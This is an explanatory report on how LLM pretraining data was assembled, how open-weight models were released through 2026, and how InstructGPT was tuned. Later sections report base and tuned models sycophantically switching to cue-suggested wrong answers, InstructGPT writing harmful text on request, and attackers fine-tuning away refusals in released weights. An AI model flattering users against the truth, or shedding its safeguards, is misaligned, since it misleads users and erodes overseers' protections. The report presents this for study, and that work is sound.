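Rae and colleagues built MassiveText, a collection of 2.35 billion documents, to train Gopher. Their own collection of web pages supplied 48 percent of the training text and books another 27 percent. The rest was news, code, Wikipedia and C4, an older cleaned-up web crawl. They filtered web pages with simple rules. A page had to have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least two of eight common English words such as "the" and "with". They chose these rules over OpenAI's method of comparing pages with a reference collection because that method could exclude dialects and styles that are rare in such collections.

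EleutherAI published its corpus, the Pile, for others to use. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists 22 sources. A filtered web crawl makes up only 18 percent of the corpus, three collections of books 15 percent and biomedical papers 14 percent. The rest includes preprints, computer code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. The better sources appear up to three times. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, and Stability AI trained the first StableLM models on an enlarged version.

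BigScience wanted people who knew each language to choose the text for BLOOM. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) describes events with local research groups where participants catalogued 252 sources. Community-selected text makes up 62 percent of the 1.6-terabyte corpus. The rest comes from OSCAR, a multilingual collection of crawled text, which native speakers helped filter. The languages are very unevenly represented. Those of the African linguistic area have 0.4 gigabytes in total, Indonesian has 18, and the languages of Eurasia, including English, have 1,322.

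Meta trained the first LLaMA only on sources it described as publicly available. Touvron and colleagues took 67 percent of the text from Common Crawl and 15 percent from C4. Code, Wikipedia and books each supplied 4.5 percent. Preprints and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied the rest.

By 2024 a developer could assemble a corpus almost entirely from other groups' datasets. Bellagente and colleagues combined 28 datasets for StableLM 2 and chose the proportions by training several models on different mixes. Falcon's web corpus, RefinedWeb, was the largest, at 33 percent of the mix. About 7 percent was code, and another 7 percent was non-English web text.

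### RefinedWeb step by step

The Chinchilla rule implies that a model the size of GPT-3 needs roughly ten times as much text as the largest public English datasets held in early 2023. Curated sources could not supply that much, so Penedo, Malartic and colleagues tried to make crawled text good enough to replace them (*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, 2023).

The RefinedWeb pipeline first filters pages by web address. It drops pages from a blocklist of 4.6 million sites, nearly all pornographic, and pages whose addresses contain certain words. The list also blocked some harmless blogging platforms, which the team found by hand and restored. The filter does not check the text of the page, because banning words there tends to remove medical and legal pages too. Penedo and colleagues also excluded Wikipedia, Reddit, GitHub and other standard curated sources, so that RefinedWeb's quality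 could not come from them.

A program then extracts the main text from each page's code, leaving out menus, headers and advertisements. Next, a classifier identifies the language. The pipeline discards pages that are not in English, as well as pages where no language scores at least 0.65, since the latter usually contain no natural text. After this step, 48 percent of the original documents remain.

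The quality rules, taken from Gopher, remove pages with unsuitable lengths or word patterns and pages that repeat many lines or phrases. Another filter works line by line and deletes remnants such as "3 likes" or "sign-in". If the affected lines contain more than 5 percent of a page's words, it drops the whole page. After this filtering, 23 percent of the original documents remain.

Many of these are near-copies, such as licence pages that differ only in a name. To find them, the pipeline uses a method called MinHash. It divides each page into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of different runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two pages together. Comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take far too long. Instead, a hash function turns every run into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each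 page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number is equal to s. RefinedWeb's pipeline uses 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20, and counts two pages as duplicates if all 20 numbers match in at least one group. The probability of this is

P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The program matches two pages as duplicates about 99 percent of the time when their similarity is 0.8, 76 percent when it is 0.75 and 0.04 percent when it is 0.5. It keeps one page from each cluster of duplicates.

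Exact deduplication then cuts any run of more than 50 tokens that also occurs word for word elsewhere. In all, the pipeline removes nearly 90 percent of the original documents. About 5 trillion tokens remain, of which the Technology Innovation Institute released 600 billion.

### Web text against curated text

Penedo and colleagues tested the result by training models that differed only in their training text. They trained the models with 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens and those with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six tests of common sense, reading and science.

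| Training text | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| C4 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| OSCAR (2021) | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| RefinedWeb before deduplication | 54.3 | 58.2 |
| The Pile | 53.4 | 57.9 |
| RefinedWeb before filtering and deduplication | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| OSCAR (2022) | 52.7 | 55.9 |

Models trained on RefinedWeb score higher than models trained on the Pile, by 2.8 points at the smaller size and 1.9 at the larger. Their lead over models trained on C4, which is also web text, is small enough to be due to chance. Models trained on the uncleaned crawl do slightly worse than those trained on the Pile, so the advantage comes from the cleaning.

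The team also trained models with 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb. These clearly outperformed public models trained on the Pile and roughly matched GPT-3 models of similar size. The team also used its own code to train a model on the Pile. That model scored about the same as another group's, so the training setup is unlikely to explain the RefinedWeb models' lead.

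This is good evidence that well-cleaned web text can match a curated corpus on common tests, though Penedo and colleagues could not afford to train their larger models more than once to measure the variation between runs. Their 18 tests also don't cover programming, and RefinedWeb leaves out code from GitHub, which makes up 95 gigabytes of the Pile. Falcon's final training mix still included 16 percent curated text, according to Almazrouei and colleagues.

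### When removing duplicates helps

Biderman and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with and without the Pile's near-duplicates and found no clear benefit from removing them, but Penedo and colleagues found that deduplication improved results for every training corpus they tried. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the gain was 2.9 points for the 2022 version of OSCAR, 1.1 for the Pile, 0.6 for the 2021 version of OSCAR and 0.2 for C4.

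The two results are closer than they first appear. The gain from deduplication is large only on the 2022 version of OSCAR, which its distributors had not deduplicated. When Penedo and colleagues plotted Pythia's scores on their own set of tests, the deduplicated models scored slightly higher.

Duplicates in the Pile also differ from duplicates on the web. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia et al., 2023) examined ten corpora and found that more than 60 percent of the Pile's documents are duplicates, largely because EleutherAI repeated its better sources on purpose. Much of the repeated text on the web is spam and boilerplate, and removing extra copies of it probably helps a model more than removing extra copies of medical papers.

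The effect of deduplication also depends on what replaces the duplicates. Penedo and colleagues had plenty of web text, so their models trained on new pages instead. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, and EleutherAI went through it about one and a half times to reach 300 billion. Both sets of Pythia models therefore trained on roughly the same amount of distinct text, and deduplication mainly changed which parts were repeated. Penedo and colleagues also removed 45 percent of the Pile, compared with EleutherAI's 30 percent, because they cut exact repeats within documents too.

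Nobody has tested these explanations against one another, and deduplication does not always help, even with web text. In *RedPajama* (2024), removing exact duplicates from one web snapshot raised the score on three of seven tests and lowered it on the other four. Rae and colleagues, however, found substantial improvements when they deduplicated Gopher's web pages. Developers also deduplicate because models are less likely to memorise and reproduce passages that appear only once in the training data.

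### Books, personal details and toxic text

Gao and colleagues say that most of the Pile's books came from Books3, a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. They included its 101 gigabytes of fiction and non-fiction because books help a model learn to handle long passages and tell coherent stories. Meta also used Books3 for LLaMA. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in both the Pile and RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, is the same 28-million-token social science encyclopedia, taken from Books3.

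Less is known about the books in the closed corpora. Brown and colleagues do not identify the two collections used for GPT-3. Rae and colleagues report that MassiveText has 4 million books, dating from 1500 to 2008, but do not name the source.

Elazar and colleagues also found that personal information and toxic language were common in the corpora they examined. The personal information includes email and IP addresses, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Rae and colleagues thought MassiveText probably contained personal information too.

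Automatic classifiers rate only a small share of most corpora as toxic. Rae and colleagues scored passages from MassiveText with Perspective, a tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or disrespectful, and 0.8 percent scored above 0.5. An earlier study, which scored whole documents, found 4.3 percent for GPT-2's training data, compared with about 0.6 percent for MassiveText by the same method. Penedo and colleagues found RefinedWeb about as toxic as the Pile. DeepMind chose not to remove toxic text from Gopher's data, partly because a model needs examples to recognise it and partly because such filters can also remove harmless text by or about minorities.

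### The Common Pile

Copyright complaints have since led to the removal of the Pile from public hosting. In response, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built a corpus of only public-domain and openly licensed text, described in *The Common Pile v0.1*. It contains about 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, patents, code, American books published before 1929, and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

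An open licence lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, so licences that forbid commercial use do not qualify. Many websites attach an open licence to work they do not own, so Kandpal and colleagues excluded sources whose licence information they did not trust. For web pages, they searched for Creative Commons notices and then checked the thousand largest sites by hand. They also excluded text written by language models, because it is unclear who can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

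Open licences do not completely settle the ethical question. Few authors who chose one years ago had language models in mind. EleutherAI's blog post about the release, *The Common Pile v0.1*, notes that no widely used licence explicitly mentions AI.

The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on a filtered version of the corpus. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, outperformed models of the same size and training length, including the first LLaMA 7B, on more than half of the tests. It did particularly well on programming and academic knowledge and worse on everyday common sense. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2 7B.

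Whether web text is better training data depends partly on the test. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on several corpora. FineWeb, a heavily filtered web corpus, gave the best results on most tests, but Comma's training data did better on the two that measure scientific and academic knowledge. That data did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, two common-sense tests that Penedo and colleagues had included among their six. Models do better on HellaSwag when their training data includes text about hobbies, sports and personal life, subjects covered better on the web than in openly licensed sources.

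A developer in 2025 could thus match the LLaMA models of 2023 at this size without unlicensed text. Matching current models is much harder, because the supply of licensed text is small. Some sources appeared six times in Comma's first trillion tokens and up to sixteen times in the longer run. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored higher than either Comma model on most tests. EleutherAI similarly attributes FineWeb's lead to the size of its text pool, since a developer with much more text can discard more of it.

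Most commercial developers have responded to copyright disputes by disclosing less about their training data. According to EleutherAI, dozens of lawsuits have barely changed where companies get their text, but researchers at some companies say they cannot publish work on data because of the lawsuits. This secrecy makes it harder to tell what a base model has learned before tuning begins.

### Instructions and model-written text in pretraining

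"Base model" originally suggested a network that had only learned to continue ordinary documents. The distinction between base and tuned models was never perfect, since 5 percent of the Pile consists of Stack Exchange questions and answers, which resemble tuning data. Developers now also add such text on purpose. *Dolma* (2024) notes that OpenAI included mathematics problems from GSM8K, a common benchmark, in a tiny part of GPT-4's pretraining mix. Web crawls made since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also contain chatbot conversations that users have posted.

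StableLM 2 is one of the best-documented cases of a model pretrained partly on instruction data. Bellagente and colleagues rewrote existing datasets as tasks such as summarising a text, judging its sentiment or answering a question, and added a collection of instructions with answers. Over three passes, this material supplied 20.4 billion tokens, about 1 percent of pretraining. The later SFT stage used about 827,000 conversations. Even if each had filled the maximum length of 4,096 tokens, three passes would come to only 10.2 billion tokens. StableLM 2 was therefore trained on at least twice as much instruction text during pretraining as during SFT.

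One per cent is too little to matter for some purposes. Comma's data also includes a collection of task examples, and when Kandpal and colleagues left it out of a small model's training, only the HellaSwag score dropped noticeably. But they measured knowledge and common sense, not how readily the model follows instructions. Bellagente and colleagues found it hard to separate pretrained models from tuned ones. They listed Microsoft's Phi models with the tuned models in their comparisons because Phi's training data and intended uses resemble those of an assistant, although Phi may only have been pretrained.

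Alibaba used tuned models from the previous generation to help filter and balance Qwen2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it, according to Gupta, Zhang and colleagues' (2026) account of the Qwen2.5 technical report in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. Qwen2.5 base models have therefore learned partly from text that an assistant selected or produced.

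Gupta and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 base model also behaves unusually. They gave base and tuned models from five families multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a remark that a wrong answer seems right. They counted how often each model switched from the correct answer to the wrong one suggested by the cue. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. Three other families showed a similar gap. The Qwen2.5 7B base model switched 5,580 times, more than the roughly 3,680 times its tuned version did.

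Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model-filtered and model-written text may have contributed, but their comparison cannot test this. If they are right, an experiment that applies the same tuning to Llama and Qwen base models starts from different points, because the Qwen base model already behaves in some ways like an assistant.

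## What was released and where each family stands in 2026

To tune a model, an outsider needs a copy of its weights (the trained parameters) or a developer who will run the tuning for them. The base weights let the outsider start from the model as it was before any tuning. With the training data and code, researchers can also change the pretraining and repeat it, or restart it from partway through if they have intermediate checkpoints. The licence determines what they may do with the result.

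| Release | Base weights | Training data | Intermediate checkpoints | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | No | No | MIT-style |
| GPT-3 (2020) and later flagships | No | No | No | Use through OpenAI's services |
| gpt-oss (2025) | No, only tuned | No | No | Apache 2.0 |
| Gopher (2021) | No | No | No | Never released |
| BLOOM (2022) | Yes | Part | Some | Own licence, bans some uses |
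| Pythia (2023) | Yes | Yes | 154 per model | Apache 2.0 |
| LLaMA (2023) | On application | No | No | Non-commercial research |
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 (2023–2025) | Yes | No | No | Own licence |
| Muse Glimmer (2026) | None announced | No | No | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open (2026) | None announced | No | No | Own licence, limits commercial use |
| Falcon-7B and 40B (2023) | Yes | Part | No | Apache 2.0 |
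| Falcon-180B (2023) | Yes | Part | No | Own licence |
| Falcon-H1 (2025) | Yes | Small sample | No | Own licence |
| StableLM 2 1.6B (2024) | Yes | Public datasets, listed | One | Own licence, charges for commercial use |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that let anyone use, change and sell the work. Of the seven families, only BLOOM and Pythia came with both the full pretraining code and a series of checkpoints.

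### GPT and Gopher

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and held back the largest version until November because it feared misuse, such as automated fake news. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only by sending text to OpenAI's servers and getting the model's continuation back. OpenAI later let customers tune some of its models, but it ran the training itself and kept the weights. Customers can therefore use only the tuning methods OpenAI offers, and they lose a tuned model if OpenAI withdraws it.

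In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one model with 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active per token, and another with 21 billion, 3.6 billion of them active. OpenAI tuned both with reinforcement learning methods similar to those it used for o3, one of its commercial reasoning models, and did not release a base version of either. Anyone who tunes gpt-oss therefore starts with the reasoning style, refusals and chat format that OpenAI chose. That may suit a company that wants a working assistant, but it makes gpt-oss a poor choice for research on what pretraining contributes.

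DeepMind published detailed measurements of Gopher but did not release the weights of Gopher or Chinchilla. The Gopher line ended after Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023, and the combined group developed the Gemini models instead. Google has released open-weight models since 2024, but they belong to a separate family called Gemma.

### From LLaMA to Muse

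Meta offered the first LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly. Meta released Llama 2 that July under a licence that allowed most commercial use but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Meta published base versions alongside tuned ones up to Llama 4 in April 2025.

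A year later Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. According to Quartz, Meta hoped to open later versions. Muse Spark's training data drew on several outside open models, including Alibaba's Qwen. A Meta spokesperson called the method distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

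Meta returned to open weights on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from its larger Muse system. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the model's Apache licence as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also promised that day to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

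Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. The licence is free for many developers but limits commercial use. By then Meta had a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would open that one too.

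Meta encourages outsiders to tune these models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces tools for SFT and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. But Meta didn't announce a base version with either Muse release, and it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it. A researcher who wants a Meta model without Meta's tuning probably still has to use Llama.

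### BLOOM, Pythia, Falcon and StableLM

BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence, which allows commercial use and modification but bans specific uses, such as giving medical advice. Anyone who distributes a tuned version must include the same restrictions. BigScience was a temporary workshop, and BLOOM has no direct successor. Hugging Face later helped run BigCode, a similar open project for code models, which released StarCoder in 2023.

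Pythia has no larger or newer generation either, but it remains a standard research tool. Biderman and colleagues designed it for controlled experiments, where its age matters less than its checkpoints and known order of training data. All its models are base models. The main gap in its openness is now that its training dataset, the Pile, is no longer publicly hosted.

Falcon is still an active family. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) at first asked for royalties from businesses that earned more than a million dollars from Falcon-40B, but soon switched the model to the Apache 2.0 licence. For Falcon-180B it went back to its own licence, which restricts companies from selling access to the model as a service. Generations of smaller models followed in 2024. In May 2025 TII released Falcon-H1, a set of hybrid models with up to 34 billion parameters. Each layer combines attention with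 a state-space component, which carries forward a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of a cache that grows with every token.

The European Open Source AI Index rates models on fourteen aspects of openness. According to its Falcon entry, both base and tuned weights of Falcon-H1 are available, but no training code was found and only a small sample of the pretraining data is available. That sample comes from RefinedWeb, and the entry's description of the data dates from the 2023 models. The index does not count the licence as open.

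TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) presents two more models from January 2026, Falcon-H1 Arabic and the reasoning model Falcon-H1R 7B. TII calls Falcon-H1R 7B open source, a term companies often use for any downloadable model, whatever its licence.

Stability AI released the StableLM 2 1.6B base model with an additional checkpoint from just before the final lowering of the learning rate. The earlier checkpoint is useful to anyone who wants to continue pretraining on their own text, because a finished model tends to get worse temporarily when its learning rate is raised again. Commercial users had to pay for a membership. The family appears to have ended with a 12-billion-parameter version in April 2024, and Stability AI now concentrates on images, video and audio.

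### Which models developers tune now

Most developers who tune an open model in 2026 start from Qwen. The best public evidence is download figures from Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. Lambert and Brand (2026) used these figures in *The ATOM Report* to track about 1,500 prominent language models from November 2023. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads and Llama had 476 million.

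Downloads are a weak measure of tuning. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model each night adds a download each time, while a company that copies a model once and serves millions of customers adds only one. In Lambert and Brand's figures, models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads.

Derivatives are more informative. These are models made from another model and uploaded, usually with a tag that names the parent. Lambert and Brand count derivatives that have more than five downloads and a parent on their list, excluding copies merely repackaged to run on home computers. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent.

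Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen's total is 4.7 times that of the Llama repositories, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. The report also puts Qwen's growth at 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, a rate that would have brought its total to about 175,000 by the end of November. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), gives a similar figure of more than 170,000, taken from Hugging Face's autumn report.

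Alibaba reports higher figures. It told Fortune (2026) that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives, and it claims over 3 billion downloads. Hugging Face recorded about 2.05 billion downloads for Qwen in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. According to CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, Alibaba's download total is cumulative and includes other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. These differences in counting may also explain some of the extra derivatives. Qwen is far ahead in every count.

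None of these figures shows how many people start from a base model, because Hugging Face's "base_model" tag can name any parent model, including one that its developer has already tuned. For example, a derivative of Qwen's chat model counts the same as a derivative of Qwen's base model.

The models people tune also differ from those they run. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, gave Lambert and Brand monthly data on its ten most-used open models. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models accounted for 31 percent of the tokens and those of Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, for 27 percent. No Llama model was in the top ten. DeepSeek's best-known models are very large, while Qwen comes in many small sizes that a university group can afford to train.

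According to Hugging Face, a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough to train Muse Glimmer using SFT with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Full SFT takes eight such GPUs, and full reinforcement learning with GRPO usually takes more than eight. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which Forkast lists among the large Chinese open-weight releases of July and August 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than ninety times as many as Muse Glimmer.

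Companies with more money do tune the large Chinese models. Cursor, which makes programming software, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026, and a developer soon found a Kimi model name in its network traffic. Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open* reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started with Kimi K2.5 and used reinforcement learning to improve its coding. Heavybit invests in software companies and has an interest in the conclusion in its title, but the facts of this case are clear enough.

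Such borrowing is now common in the United States. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), summarises a Hugging Face report on the first seven months of 2026. According to the report, most American open releases above 100 billion parameters started from Chinese models. Many of these were only compressed copies or adaptations to particular chips, so their share of releases overstates how much new tuning took place.

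### Base versions are becoming rarer

Developers still publish some base models, but outsiders can no longer expect them with every release. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka noticed that one technical report from early 2026 compared its base model with a fairly old rival, and guessed that this was because many companies now share only their tuned models. The newsletter Interconnects AI described the many sizes of Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, as "some of them even with base models", which suggests that people expected base models much less than they had when Llama 2 was released.

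These are remarks by close observers, and nobody seems to have published a systematic count. The reasons are also uncertain. Developers may think few customers want a base model, or they may not want to give competitors a convenient starting point. Mid-training has also made it less obvious which checkpoint to call the base.

Alibaba has changed its policy on releasing weights more than once. It released Qwen3-Max without weights in September 2025. AI Central reported in April 2026 that Alibaba had kept each later top model closed too, while promising to open "developer-friendly sizes". Then in August 2026 it released the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters. A research group that builds its work on one company's models cannot count on getting the weights of the next generation.

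The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, are an alternative that comes with training data, code and many checkpoints. Fully open releases take up a lot of space, and Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face would roughly triple Ai2's storage on its platform, to nearly two petabytes. For experiments on pretraining, OLMo is the natural modern counterpart to Pythia.

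Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fully open models exist outside that group. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code.

### The dispute over releasing base weights

Publishing base weights helps research because measuring the effects of tuning requires the model from before and after. Gupta and colleagues could compare the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B only because Meta had released both. Only OpenAI can make that comparison for gpt-oss, since it hasn't released the base model. Other researchers can remove some of the effects of tuning by training gpt-oss further on ordinary text, but they can't check the result against the original base model.

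Independence matters more to companies and governments. Nolan describes an essay in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Mozilla makes a similar case, using the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little or no commercial market. An organisation that holds a model's weights can keep using and changing it after the developer loses interest. Both arguments also apply to tuned weights, though a base model gives the organisation more freedom to decide how its assistant behaves.

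The main objection to releasing weights is also that release is permanent. OpenAI warns that once it has released weights, determined attackers could fine-tune the model to bypass its refusals or make it better at causing harm, and OpenAI could not add safeguards or revoke access. For a smaller model such as Muse Glimmer, an attacker could do this with the same single GPU that is enough for harmless SFT. Anyone who has the weights of Muse Spark Open can likewise try to train away the extra safety training Meta gave it.

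This is a strong argument against releasing dangerous models, but a weaker one for releasing only the tuned version. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, so releasing it saves an attacker the work of removing that training. If removing it takes little work, withholding the base gives little protection. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, as OpenAI did with some biological material for gpt-oss, may give more durable protection because it affects what the model knows.

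To measure the danger before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI used its own advanced training tools to tune the model as an attacker might, once for biology and chemistry and once for computer hacking. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached what the company classes as high capability. In most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the tuned version without such tuning, so OpenAI judged that its release would add little to what was already available.

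That test is better evidence than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests. However, it covers only gpt-oss-120b, and others may later achieve more with better methods than OpenAI's staff did in 2025. Comparing each new model with existing ones also allows risk to accumulate, because each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of developers could each add only a little risk and together add a lot.

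Supporters of open weights can reply that withholding one model delays wide access only briefly. 凤凰网 cites Hugging Face's estimate that leading open models match the scores of the best closed ones after two to five months. But that gap depends on developers continuing to release their strongest models, the practice in dispute. A few months could also help if defenders use them to fix the weaknesses a new model can find.

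Governments have so far left most of these decisions to developers. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin points out that the exemption doesn't cover the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Among the seven families' models with published totals, Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that many, and Falcon-180B took far fewer.

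## How GPT and Gopher models were tuned with human feedback

In 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind described how they tuned their base models with human feedback. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. DeepMind built GopherCite, which supports its answers with quotations, and then Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow explicit rules. These accounts are old, but they are more detailed than large companies usually publish, and they include a few experiments relevant to how much the base model matters.

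### InstructGPT's labellers and prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write and rank answers. Ouyang and colleagues chose people who mostly agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and who wrote good replies to delicate requests. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent.

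InstructGPT learned the preferences of a small group of labellers who followed OpenAI's instructions and asked its researchers about difficult cases. To find out whether others shared these preferences, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did.

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labellers added |
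|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labellers had to write the first prompts because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. OpenAI then put early versions of InstructGPT, tuned only with SFT, on a public test page and collected the prompts customers typed there. Nearly half were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an outline, while 12 percent were open questions and 11 percent were requests for ideas. More than 96 percent of the data was in English.

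OpenAI told the labellers to prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when the request was harmful. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### One reward model for three sizes

OpenAI tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it would have made PPO need much more compute. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results whether they started the reward model from the base 6B model, its SFT version or a version tuned on public question-answering datasets.

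They also tested how well reward models predict the preferences of new labellers by splitting the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6 percent of the new group's preferences correctly, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they had trained on. Labellers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, so the reward models predicted a new labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would.

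In the PPO stage, each model wrote 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them. The first models trained this way did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including HellaSwag, translation from French, and the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it might lead developers to prefer untuned models.

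OpenAI addressed the drop in test scores by continuing some pretraining during PPO. For every answer the model generated, it was also trained to predict eight passages from GPT-3's original training data, and each update combined both objectives. This made the drops smaller on all the tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the tuned model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those from the model tuned without the added pretraining.

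Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD, and measuring the penalty from base GPT-3 instead of the SFT model made little difference. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts never use. Pretraining text draws on a much wider range of skills.

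### A small tuned model against a large base model

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3B-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175B-parameter GPT-3 base model, even when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. When both models had 175B parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons and over prompted GPT-3 in 71 percent.

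The test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

Tuning took much less computing than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop-days and PPO with the added pretraining text took 60, together less than 2 percent of the pretraining total. These figures exclude the reward model, trial runs and the labellers' wages. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that tuning existing models was then a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

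The success of small tuned models doesn't show that tuning can replace a good base model. GPT-3's most obvious failing was that it often didn't attempt the task. For example, when asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more story prompts. A small model that attempts the task can easily be preferred to GPT-3 without knowing more. On TruthfulQA, the larger InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, but the 1.3B model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. Labellers' preference for the tuned models also rose with size, even though all three sizes had the same reward model and much the same training.

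The base model also seems to have contributed a great deal to InstructGPT's abilities. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and explain computer code, although both were rare in the tuning data. It had presumably learned French and code in pretraining, and tuning taught it to carry out requests. However, it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

Another experiment showed that the choice of tuning data can matter a lot even when the base model is the same. OpenAI fine-tuned the 175B model separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which rewrite standard language tests as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78 percent of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79 percent. Both models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 prompts.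 FLAN and T0 consist largely of tasks with short, easily checked answers, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted longer pieces of writing.

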